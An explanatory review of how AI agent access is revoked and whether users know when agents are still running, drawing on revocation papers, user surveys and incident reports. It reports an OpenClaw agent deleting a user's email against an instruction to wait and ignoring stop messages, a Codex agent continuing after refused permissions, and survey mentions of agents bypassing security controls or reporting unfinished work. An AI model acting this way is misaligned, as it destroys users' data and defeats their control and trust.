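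In an experiment with five sub-agents running on GPT-4o mini, Deochake killed the parent agent and counted the sub-agents' subsequent tool calls. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, the sub-agents made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds, when the measurement ended, and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. The paper's claim of a 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with a full hour, the worst case for a token that nobody revokes. Access would end sooner if the provider revoked tokens promptly and its services checked for revocation.

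The drawback is that missing heartbeats can interrupt jobs. With the recommended settings, a 40-second network failure freezes every sub-agent, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Occasional losses matter much less. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, services wrongly refused 0.15% of logins. An operator can allow a longer grace period, but each extra 10 seconds also lets a zombie keep acting for 10 more seconds. For a planned disconnection, the parent can instead prepare heartbeats in advance. But if it prepared enough for an eight-hour night and somebody then shut it down, the sub-agents could use them for the rest of the night unless the operator also changed the parent's key.

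If the parent agent runs on a user's laptop, closing the lid stops the heartbeats, and sub-agents in the cloud lose their access within a minute. That suits a user who meant to stop the work, but not one who expected a report in the morning. If the parent runs in the cloud and the user forgets about it, its sub-agents stay authorized for as long as it runs.

### Revocation that covers delegated and queued work

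Suppose a user's AI travel agent has reserved a hotel room and queued a message telling another service to confirm it. The user then cancels the task, sees the process end, and revokes the agent's token. The other service can still read the message and confirm the room. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a similar case to show that these three steps, even together, don't guarantee that nothing more will be done on the user's behalf.

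| What she learns | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepted her cancellation | The request reached the task | Queued messages and delegated work may go ahead |
| The process has ended | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, schedules and credentials may remain |
| The provider revoked the token | Services that check with the provider will reject that token | Credentials derived from it may work, and a service may complete what it has already accepted |

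Their goal, which they call root-scoped authorization quiescence, concerns one original permission, the "root". The goal is met when no covered service will accept another action that depends on the root and the system has accounted for every relevant action that a service accepted earlier. The agent may still be running, because other work can continue under other permissions.

To reach that state, the system first retires the permission so that nobody can create new credentials from it. Each service then installs a fence, a check that rejects any later action relying on the retired permission. Finally, the system matches every message between services with a record of what the recipient did with it. Without this step, two services could each report that they had no work left while a message was still travelling between them. The system reports "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate",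 and it never counts a missing response as success.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all came out as they had specified. In the central comparison, a program had already scheduled an action when the order to stop arrived. The action went ahead in both cases where the system only acknowledged the cancellation, and in the one case where it retired the permission without a fence. When the system retired the permission and used a fence, the fence blocked the action in both cases. All the cases ran locally without any outside service, so they test the logic but not whether real email or payment companies could or would take part.

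Legitimate work can continue after a user withdraws permission if it has separate permission. When two colleagues share an agent and one withdraws her permission, the agent may continue the shared work under the other's, but only after a fresh check and a recorded switch. A long job that depends on her permission alone has to stop. Zhu and Wang also prove that if a service offers neither a reliable record of pending work nor a way to block it, nobody outside the service can safely certify that the work is over. A user connected to even one such service would see "indeterminate" while that remained true.

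*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even complete revocation can't recall information that has already reached someone. The review also shows how delegation can exceed a user's permission before she revokes anything. If she authorizes one purchase and the agent asks two sub-agents to buy one item each, she can end up with two items even though both sub-agents obeyed their limits. The system can prevent this by reserving the purchase for one sub-agent before it buys.

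### Whether users can change earlier permissions

Even with these mechanisms, the user depends on a control that lets her change her mind. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 designs for letting users set an agent's permissions, nearly all from research papers. Only six clearly allowed a user to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two designs learned rules from the user's decisions to allow or refuse an action but gave her no way to undo those rules. With these designs, a user who clicked "allow" once in a hurry could set a rule for every similar action afterwards.

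The researchers also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and found that most did let users edit earlier permissions. This makes sense, because a research prototype can demonstrate a new way to block attacks without a settings page, while a product has customers who return to it for months. The comparison pits published designs against only five well-known products, so it doesn't show that commercial agents are better in general.

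An agent's own rules are separate from its credentials. Blocking the Gmail tool in an agent's settings may stop the agent from using it while the company still holds a working token. A setting may also control less than its name suggests. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking them, even though it was set to "Needs approval". They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which has since been retired.

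Claude Cowork was also an exception in that Michael and Roesner found no control in the app for taking back access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but a user who reopened an old session from the app's history, even just to check a detail, gave the agent access to the folder again. As far as they could tell, a user could end the access permanently only by uninstalling the app or through the computer's operating system, if it allowed that. They tested Cowork before Anthropic began moving its tasks to the cloud in July, so the current version may behave differently.

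## Surveys and interviews: what users know about agents and account access

A control for revoking an agent's access helps only users who remember that the agent has access. Two teams have measured how well people remember which ordinary, non-agent apps have access to their accounts. Many of these apps got access through OAuth, as AI agents do, and they could keep it after people stopped using them.

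### What Google users remembered

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 432 people whether they had ever given an outside app access to their Google account, for instance to manage their calendar or send email. About 52% remembered doing so, and 47% answered "no" or "unsure".

Of these people, 214 returned for a second survey and installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps with access to their account. The list showed at least one app for 143 of them, including 52 of the 95 who had earlier answered "no" or "unsure". The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

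| Answer in the first survey | App on the list | No app on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered giving access | 91 | 28 | 119 |
| "No" or "unsure" | 52 | 43 | 95 |
| Total | 143 | 71 | 214 |

(The top row may include up to four people who gave neither answer.)

Of the 143 people with a connected app, 52 (36%) didn't remember connecting any, though some of them were only unsure, not wrong. The 28 people who remembered giving access but had no app on the list weren't necessarily wrong either, because the question was whether they had ever given access, and they may have withdrawn it since. To find people who wrongly think an app still has access, the researchers would have had to ask whether any app has access now.

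The second survey also tested whether people remembered particular apps. The extension showed each person their newest app, their oldest and a random one, or fewer if they didn't have three. A third of the people with apps couldn't recall authorizing at least one of the apps shown, and 49% hadn't known that at least one could access their Google data. This was a fairly easy test, since participants had just spent a minute looking at Google's list.

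Participants remembered old permissions at least as well as new ones. They recalled authorizing 81% of the oldest apps and 74% of the newest, a difference small enough to be chance. This may be because people keep using the apps they connected long ago and like, and so are reminded of them. Users have less reason to open an agent that works on a schedule, so they may not get that reminder.

Apps had held account access for 285 days on average, and one had held it for almost seven years. About 80% of the people with apps said they rarely or never reviewed the list of apps with access. After seeing the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one app. The odds of someone wanting to remove an app were about six times lower if that person had used the app in the past month.

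Several participants complained that an app still had access after they deleted it from their phone. One was "unaware these permissions were still on the app". The user with the morning email agent might make the same mistake. The researchers don't say how many participants made it, so the comments show only that some people do.

Nearly everyone wanted a reminder to review the list at least once a year. One participant asked Google to show when each app had last used their data, to find out whether apps were using it "even when I have not used the app in a while". That date would also help someone who has forgotten about an agent, because a list of permissions looks the same whether the agent is idle or reads their mail every morning.

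About half the participants said they would change their settings after the survey, but nobody checked whether they did. Balash and colleagues warn that people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted and suggest treating figures like this as an upper limit.

### Fitness-tracker users who counted their apps

Zufferey, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues surveyed 628 people in the United States who wore an Apple, Fitbit or Garmin tracker and had shared its data with at least one outside app (*"Revoked just now!" Users' Behaviors toward Fitness-Data Sharing with Third-Party Applications*, 2023). Participants first guessed the number of such apps "off the top of their heads", then followed illustrated instructions to the right settings page and counted them.

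Almost half (49%) guessed too low, 35% were right and 16% guessed too high. Unlike Balash and colleagues' first survey, this one compared what people believed about the current state of their account with its actual state, and it could detect errors in both directions.

However, it is not entirely clear what the participants were guessing. The paper says in one place that the question was about the apps people "currently use" and in another that it was about the apps with access to their data. If participants understood it the first way, some of those who guessed too low may have left out apps they knew they had stopped using. That could explain a good part of the gap, because 63% of them had at least one connected app that they no longer actively used.

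Most participants (64%) had never withdrawn an app's access, and 8% didn't know they could. The researchers asked participants with unused apps why they had left the access in place and sorted their answers.

| Reason for leaving an unused app connected | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Comfortable sharing the data, or not interested in managing access | 30% |
| Forgot about the app | 29% |
| Might use the app again | 27% |
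| Didn't know about the sharing or how to manage it | 19% |
| Found managing access a hassle | 4% |

Some people gave more than one reason. The paper's summary presents the 29% as a share of all users, but only people with unused apps answered the question, so probably closer to 18% of all participants had left an app connected because they forgot it. About twice as many didn't mind the access or expected to want it again. A researcher who finds an unused agent still connected to someone's email therefore can't assume the owner made a mistake.

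Participants also overestimated what apps could do after losing access. An app can keep the data it has already copied but can't fetch more. Yet 18% of participants thought an app could still collect new data, and 62% thought it could still use the old permission to fetch earlier data it hadn't saved. Fitbit and Garmin users also thought more of their profile was public than was the case. A person can therefore underestimate both how many apps have access and how well removing them works.

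The researchers also invited participants to draw how their data reached an outside app. Apple's health app passes data to other apps on the phone itself, while Fitbit and Garmin send it through their servers. The researchers judged 56% of the 132 drawings they could assess to be incorrect. Twelve of the 70 drawings by Fitbit and Garmin owners showed the transfer happening on the phone, and 18 of the 62 by Apple owners showed it going through Apple's servers.

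This resembles the confusion between local and cloud agents. A Fitbit owner who thinks the transfer happens on her phone might expect it to stop when she deletes the outside app, but that app's servers could keep requesting her data from Fitbit's. The researchers didn't ask about deletion, so it is only a guess that users would expect this. The drawing was optional, and people who felt unsure may have skipped it, so participants as a whole may have understood less than the drawings suggest.

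### From connected apps to agents

These results may not fully carry over to agents. The most common permission Balash and colleagues found was for Google Play Games, and people are more likely to forget letting a game record their scores than letting an agent answer their email. Many agents also report their results, which reminds users that the agents are there. However, a user who connects one agent to dozens of services may remember the agent but forget some of the services.

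Both studies also examined only account access, so their findings cover people who have forgotten a permission but not people who have forgotten a schedule or a running session.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much agent users care about access. It analyzes 73,093 first-person Reddit posts from early 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The researchers used an AI model to sort the posts by what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer had got what they wanted.

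Writers tended to care more about the conditions they had set before the agent started work, such as what it could access, what it recorded and when it had to ask them, than about what it returned. So some users do think about access, but the study doesn't show whether they later remember what they granted.

The posts also suggest that people are happier with agents' work than with supervising it. Writers had got what they wanted in 68% of posts about how well the agent did a task, compared with 11% of posts about the risks it exposed them to. But people usually write about a risk because they have noticed it, so even a collection this large can't show how many had forgotten that OpenClaw could read their files.

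### What programmers say they understand

Programmers who use agents tend to rate their own understanding highly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24% said they partly did, and one person reported no understanding. In the interviews, however, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent.

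The two groups may really have differed, but the format probably mattered too. A survey respondent can tick "full understanding" without explaining anything, while an interviewee has to explain what she understands and may discover gaps as she talks. The researchers note that people usually overestimate how well they understand a subject.

Other answers in the survey also suggest that "full understanding" overstated what respondents knew. About 63% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Of the 107 who went on to answer questions about permissions, only 27% called agents transparent without qualification. By "full understanding", respondents may have meant that they understood the agent well enough to use it and check its work.

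Interviewees' knowledge came mainly from what they could see. One said they understood the agent's output and "only observable things". Another said of sub-agents' work that "you can't really perceive that". A third found individual permission requests clear but, after turning them off, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

Programmers make up for this by checking the work. In the survey, 74% reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 67% looked at its logs or written reasoning. However, 42% of those asked said they sometimes skipped the reasoning because of time, tiredness or the amount of text. Reviewing changes is a good way to check a task the programmer remembers, but it is much less useful for a background session she thinks she has ended.

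A lack of permission requests is also poor evidence that an agent has stopped. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the job. It may have found an acceptable way to do the work without the permission, but the interviewee couldn't tell.

When asked what they wanted, 58% of practitioners chose a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 46% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to look up which permissions were active. Programmers could use such a page to quickly correct a mistaken belief about access, if they thought to check it.

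Salerno and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether a particular session or permission was still active, so the 73% doesn't show how often respondents' beliefs were correct. All the respondents worked in software. Other people probably know less about how agents run, but they may also have fewer background sessions to lose track of.

### Losing track of an agent on the screen

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether people know an agent's state, though its purpose was to find out what help people need when they design agents. The researchers had 14 employees of a technology company design an agent that could order from a coffee chain's website, and then watched them run it on the real site.

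Seven of the 14 participants lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them, even though they were watching it closely. One couldn't tell whether the agent was still choosing a drink or had chosen one and was waiting for the page to load. Another had turned off the display of the agent's next steps and didn't notice it put four croissants in the cart. A third expected one item at checkout and found four.

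Half is a large share, but 14 people are too few to say much about other users. Even if Liang and colleagues had picked them at random from all agent users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The study conditions may also have added to the confusion. Participants were learning an unfamiliar design tool in a 90-minute session, and only two had used an agent before. They had to follow a web page and a chat panel at once, and some had chosen to hide part of what the agent was doing. But the researchers relied on what participants said and did, so they may have missed people who were confused but kept quiet.

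The participants never left the agent, so the study can't show what they would have believed the next day. But some of them didn't know whether the agent was working even with the window open, which is evidence against the idea that people are mistaken only because they can't see the agent. A user could already hold the wrong belief when she closes the window.

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. The interviews covered their most recent waits for an agent, which typically lasted from several seconds to several minutes. The users found it hard to predict how long a job would take, and one said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven said they switched to other work while they waited, and ten said they often watched the agent.

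Watching the agent didn't always help. The user who couldn't predict the wait also missed the moment when the agent finished, and said this happened "all the time". Until the user notices, she believes that a finished agent is still working. This wastes only a few minutes if she checks again soon, but it could waste a whole night if she has left for the day.

The way people learn how agents behave may make this worse. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out AI agents, found that participants learned by trial and error because the interfaces gave them few clear cues. Some thought they had to hand over a task one step at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, so it had nothing left to do when the user thought the job had barely begun.

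Users can quickly correct this kind of mistake by trial and error, because they are waiting for the next step and see that it doesn't come. They can learn from experience that a scheduled task keeps running after they close its window only if they come across something the task has done.

### Failures people report and failures they remember

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, several of them devoted to programming with AI. They used an AI model to find cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 categories. The model found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts.

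The most common category, with 15.4% of the cases, was agents that kept running without making progress. Agents that stopped too early made up 4.5%. The researchers grouped these two categories with agents that used too many resources, and the group's share of reports grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month between January 2025 and June 2026.

An agent running on and a user wrongly thinking it has stopped are separate problems. Someone who posts about a runaway agent has found out that it kept going. In one case that the researchers paraphrase, the agent "tried to stop itself 294 times", which the user could report only because they had seen it or read the log. An agent that correctly files email every morning for someone who thinks it is off wouldn't count as running on, because it is making progress. The two problems overlap when a user leaves, thinking the agent has finished,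 and the agent goes round in circles all night, but the researchers didn't count such cases separately.

The 15.4% is a share of complaints, not of users or tasks, so it depends partly on which problems annoy people enough to complain about. The researchers also checked the model against their own reading of 95 posts. It was nearly always right about the failures it reported, but it missed about a third of those the researchers had found.

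Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who regularly gave tasks to agents. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. Of the 17 people who read about an agent that kept running without making progress, 11 said this had happened to them.

Before showing the scenarios, the researchers asked everyone to describe a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and together they covered 14 of the 23 categories. After people read the scenarios, each of the 23 categories was recognized from experience by at least one person. There was almost no relation between how often people mentioned a type of failure on their own and how often they recognized it (the correlation was −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). Of the 16 people asked about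 excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

This result may be weaker evidence about memory than it seems. Participants had to describe only one incident, and most people would pick a recent or dramatic one rather than the failure they met most often. Still, if researchers studying forgotten agents asked a general question such as "What has gone wrong with your agent?", they would probably hear of few cases where an agent kept working after its user left, even from people to whom it had happened.

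Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious categories as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Examples of serious failures that are hard to notice include an agent getting around a security control, taking a drastic step without asking, or reporting work it hasn't done, all of which could happen while the user is away.

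These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, so they don't show how often people fail to notice in practice. The correlation may arise partly because a failure can seem more serious when it is hidden.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than others did, and as easier to notice than people who thought it could happen but hadn't experienced it. Perhaps experience had taught them what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed, so anyone who had the same problem and missed it would be counted as not having experienced it. A survey that relied on users' own reports of agents working after they left would have the same limitation, because users who never found out would sincerely answer that it had never happened to them.

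### Checking users' beliefs against their accounts

No published study appears to have asked agent users whether a particular task, schedule or permission is still active and then checked their answers. Researchers could do this with Zufferey and colleagues' method, asking people what they believe before having them open the relevant pages to check.

| Question to the user | Where to find the answer |
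|---|---|
| Is an agent working for you right now? | The product's list of sessions, and the processes running on the user's computer |
| Could an agent start work in the next seven days without a new request from you? | The lists of scheduled and event-triggered tasks in every agent the person has used |
| Which of your accounts can an agent get into today? | The connected-apps page of each account, and any logins saved in an agent's browser |

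Surveys should ask about an agent's schedule and its account access in separate questions, because a person can be right about the schedule and wrong about the access. They should also offer "don't know" as an answer, and researchers should count it separately from "no".

They would also need to ask about tasks that have ended. If they asked only about active tasks, they would find people who had forgotten a task that was still running, but not people who were relying on one that had stopped. They could pick some active and some expired tasks from each person's history, then name each task and ask whether it would still run.

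The results should separate people who don't know they have an active scheduled task from people who wrongly think they have one. Suppose 400 people take part, and 120 of them have an active task. If 30 of those 120 say they have none, and 14 of the other 280 say they have one, then 44 people, or 11%, are wrong. But the error rate is 25% among people with an active task and only 5% among people without one. The 25% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a more precise estimate would require more people with active tasks.

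Finding out the true state would be the hardest part. A settings page can be incomplete or out of date, and participants can misread it. Companies' records would be better evidence, if the companies and users agreed to share them. Balash and colleagues' browser extension offers a compromise. It read people's lists of apps on their own computers and sent the researchers mostly totals.

The study's invitation should also mention only the use of agents, because people who volunteer for research on "forgotten AI permissions" may check their settings before they arrive. The questions will remind people to check too, so researchers can get an unprompted answer from each person only once.

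Counting mistaken beliefs wouldn't show whether they did any harm, so the researchers could also go through the history of each task that someone wrongly thought had ended. Together with that person, they could list what the agent changed after the person thought it had ended, then ask which changes the person had noticed and what they thought had caused them. The results would provide a measured chance of noticing a change, which could replace the invented 10% in the earlier example of an hourly job.

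An experiment could then test what causes the mistakes. Researchers could ask every participant to give an agent the same small job, leave in their usual way, and say the next day whether it was still running. A randomly chosen half would see a notice when they closed the window, telling them whether the work would continue. The job would have to stop at that point for some participants and continue for others. If it always continued, a notice that merely led people to assume that agents never stop would appear to work.

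## Incident and bug reports: agents that ran or stopped contrary to expectation

Some users have publicly described misjudging what an agent was doing. Their posts, and companies' statements after break-ins, sometimes include details a survey can't provide about what the person believed, what the agent was doing at the time, how the person found out and what happened next.

### Summer Yue's inbox

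In the best-known case, a user knew her agent was running but was wrong about what would stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sending it instructions from her phone. She described the incident in posts that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to."

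The agent started deleting anyway. It posted its commands in the chat as it worked, where Yue could see them. A note on one described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than February 15 except what was on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. She told it to stop three times over the next three minutes, but it kept posting commands. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the agent's processes there.

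Yue mistakenly thought that her instruction to wait was still in force and that she could stop the agent from her phone.

She blamed the first error on compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she said the summary lost her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a "toy" inbox too small to trigger compaction. She wasn't sure compaction was the only cause. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

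OpenClaw's code probably explains the second error. The program checked each message for a stop command before passing it to the model, and until late February it recognized only "/stop" and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message. A change titled *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added more than a dozen phrases, including two of the three Yue had sent. The finished release, OpenClaw 2026.2.24, also included the third.

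| Time | Yue's message | Did it match the old list? | Does it match the new list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | A question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

Her copy probably had the old list. If so, "stop" alone would have ended the run, and each attempt to be clearer kept her message from working as a command. Readers told her at the time that a plain "stop" was built in, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Few people would guess that adding a word to "stop" disables it. The old code included an automatic test to check that "stop please" would not stop the agent. Strict matching keeps a request to look up a bus stop from ending a job, but someone watching her email disappear is unlikely to think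 about which words are on the list.

The release came out within days of her posts, and its new phrases match hers so closely that the developers probably had her case in mind. But it only partly fixes the problem. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* still doesn't list "Stop deleting my email" among its English phrases. By default, a message that doesn't match a listed phrase goes to the model at the next break in its work, and the model may not obey it. Stopping background processes that the agent has started takes a separate command. "Wait" is also no longer listed, so a user who learned the February list could now wrongly expect that word to stop the agent.

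Yue discovered within a minute or so that her messages weren't stopping the agent, because she was looking at the chat. If she had sent "Stop don't do anything" and put the phone in her pocket, she would have had good reason to believe that the agent had stopped, but it would have kept going through her inbox.

Afterwards, the agent generated an apology and saved a rule in its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file survives compaction, so the rule may help with the first error, but it doesn't address the second.

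### Where accounts of the case differ

Reports disagree about how much email Yue lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reported thousands of deleted messages. Windows Central reported hundreds, as did the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in a monitoring database whose summaries are AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails.

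"Hundreds" is the best supported of these. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent's message that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", though the agent's account of its own actions could be wrong and there is no independent count to check it against. "Entire inbox" is less plausible because the command excluded recent mail and a keep list, and Yue stopped the job early. "Deleted" may also overstate the loss, since archiving a message only removes it from the inbox and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

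The accounts also differ on smaller details. Tom's Hardware counted two orders to stop, while the screenshot shows three. Landymore dated her post to Sunday and Goldman to Monday, perhaps because they used different time zones.

All these reports rest on one person's posts and screenshots. A dozen articles have repeated them, but they document the case no better than Willison's copy of the originals, and they have introduced errors.

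### Agents that outlived their window

Other reports come from users who were wrong about whether an agent was running. Google's Antigravity, a workspace for programming with agents, has one window for managing agents and another for editing code. In *Agent Manager chat window "self-deletes" on load error*, Green described starting an agent in the first window and giving it instructions. Green then got an error message that the agent was taking too long to load, and the chat vanished. Green thought the agent was lost, but later found it in a side panel of the editing window, waiting for the next message.

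The agent was idle and did no harm, and Green posted the shortcut for finding it to help others. According to Green, the managing window stops trying and clears its display while the agent keeps running in the workspace. That is plausible, but the only reply was a request to file the report through the app, with no confirmation of the explanation.

Another Antigravity user reported the reverse display problem in a thread whose title begins *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running*. The user asked the agent to finish a Python project, and it ran the project's tests. The output showed that all 49 tests had passed in about ten seconds, but the app kept marking the task as "Running". "Stop Task" and "Cancel Task" did nothing, and no error appeared.

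The user saw the test results and soon realized that the tests had finished, but "Running" wasn't entirely false. The Mac's Activity Monitor showed several processes named "log" using nearly all the spare processing power, so something connected with the tests was apparently still running. The user had to force-quit these processes.

This happened almost every time the agent ran tests, with three models from two companies, which points to a fault in the app rather than the models. However, the report comes from one user on one computer. The user also warned that the agent may launch duplicate commands because the old ones still look active. A person might similarly start a second agent after wrongly deciding that the first had crashed.

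The Fibery user who treated reloading the page as a way to stop the AI made both errors in one conversation. The AI was working through a bulk deletion in batches at the time. Reloading the page would not have stopped a job like that, which would have continued until it finished or reached its step limit.

Later in *AI stops when tab closes*, the same user described waiting three hours for the AI to finish when "in reality it was doing nothing". It had used up its 20 steps and failed, but the error message appeared only when the user refreshed the page. Both this mistake and the earlier one arose because the chat did not show whether the AI was running. In the earlier case, the chat showed no sign of work after a reload.

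### Cursor users whose work ended

Cursor users have reported the opposite problem, that closing a window ended work they wanted to keep. In *Close button (X) should minimize to system tray instead of quitting*, a Windows user explained that clicking the X leaves chat programs such as Discord and Slack running, but quits Cursor and ends any live agent sessions. This had happened often enough that the user asked for a setting to change it.

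According to Cursor's reply, clicking its system tray icon hides the window, just as clicking the X does, but leaves the agents running. The screen looks the same after either click, so users can't easily tell whether their agents are still working. A user who learns from the tray icon that hidden agents keep working could lose a session the first time she clicks the X.

In an earlier complaint, *Cursor should continue working in the background*, the agent was writing a script for Fantanaru when Cursor restarted by itself. Fantanaru reopened it four minutes later, expecting the script to be finished, but it was half written. Fantanaru filed this as a bug. The company answered that it was a feature request, since closing the app interrupts whatever is running, and pointed to its cloud agents.

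So the software worked as intended, and the user was mistaken. *Unexpected terminal killing* (2026) describes a bug in Cursor, which has one window for agents and another for editing code. If both have the same folder open, closing the agents window also shuts down every terminal in the editing window. Users had reasonably believed those terminals would keep running. The company acknowledged the bug in reply to a Windows user whose version dated from August.

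Two months later, a Mac user wrote that the problem was still happening and supplied unusually good evidence, because each of the user's terminals was running a program that logged its own shutdown to the second. Eleven terminals closed within one second on October 14, and another six closed less than three minutes later. Six more closed on October 16 and five on October 19, for a total of 28. The user had to rebuild the long-running session that each one had held. Terminals outside Cursor kept running, which supports the user's view of the cause. The company confirmed the fault again but gave no date for a fix, and advised people not to close the agents window during important work.

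The log also shows what was running and when it ended, while the other forum posts rely on the user's memory. But the user's programs may not be agents, since programmers run many kinds of long jobs in a terminal.

### A connection that outlasted the contract

Breaches through forgotten AI tools are hard to document because companies that disclose a breach have little reason to admit they forgot a tool. SpyCloud, which sells protection against identity theft and similar threats, came close to admitting this.

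In August 2025, thieves obtained OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a sales product from Salesloft. The law firm Lowenstein describes Drift as using dozens of AI agents for jobs such as researching accounts and identifying buyers. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to copy large amounts of data from many companies. They then searched the data for passwords and other credentials. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens.

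SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident* states that the company was "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, but a token still connected Drift to SpyCloud's Salesforce records. SpyCloud believes the thieves reached standard customer-management fields, and it told its customers that data about their dealings with the company had been exposed. It cut off the token and deactivated every other link to the two products only after someone notified it of the theft.

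The statement doesn't say what SpyCloud had believed about the connection. Its staff may have forgotten it, assumed that it ended with the contract, or deliberately kept it for a while. The thieves used the token themselves, so no agent was doing anything unwanted. The case does show that an AI product's access can outlast the customer relationship, even at a security company, and that a stranger can then use that access.

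A breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, is better documented but fits this topic less well. A Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office suite from Context AI and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). Context AI detected an intruder in March 2026, stopped the intrusion and shut down the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Vercel (2026) traced the attack from the AI tool to the employee's Google account, and from there to stored settings that included some customers' credentials.

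Neither company suggests that the employee had forgotten the tool, so this isn't evidence of a mistaken belief. But Vercel did warn its customers not to assume that deleting their projects or accounts would be enough, because a stolen credential may still give access to whatever system it belongs to.

### Errors that leave no report

A single credible report is enough to show that an error happens, and sometimes how. Fantanaru expected local work to survive a restart, and Green thought a running agent had stopped. More reports like theirs wouldn't show how common either belief is, because nobody knows how many other users had the same experience and didn't report it.

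Users can report only the mistakes they discover. Someone waiting for work that has stopped is far more likely to discover the mistake than someone whose agent is still running unseen, so reports of agents that kept running are more likely to be missing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people wrongly believe their agent is still working and another 1,000 wrongly believe theirs has stopped. If 90% of the first group find out and 2% of those post about it, there will be 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 18 reports. If only 5% of the second group find out and the same fraction post, there will be 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1. The first mistake would then appear 18 times as common as the second, even though both are equally common. Correcting the count would require knowing how many people never found out, which the posts don't show.

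Publicity also skews which incidents get recorded. According to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, and speakers discussed it on the main stage of a large technology conference. It was newsworthy mainly because of her job. Even so, the AI Incident Database took nearly four months, until June 18, to create its entry, which cites one news article. The OECD's monitor gathers its cases automatically from the news. If an accountant had lost the same emails in the same way, neither would have been likely to include the case.

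The forum posts also come largely from people who are good at investigating. One checked Activity Monitor and reproduced the fault with three models, and another gave shutdown times to the second. A less technical user with the same stuck processes might notice only that her laptop was slow and blame its age.

SpyCloud's case came to light differently, because Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the affected organizations. A company could therefore learn of the misuse without noticing anything itself, but only because someone else had detected a crime. If an agent is still filing a user's email exactly as she asked it to months ago, no one else has reason to think anything is wrong, so no one will alert her.
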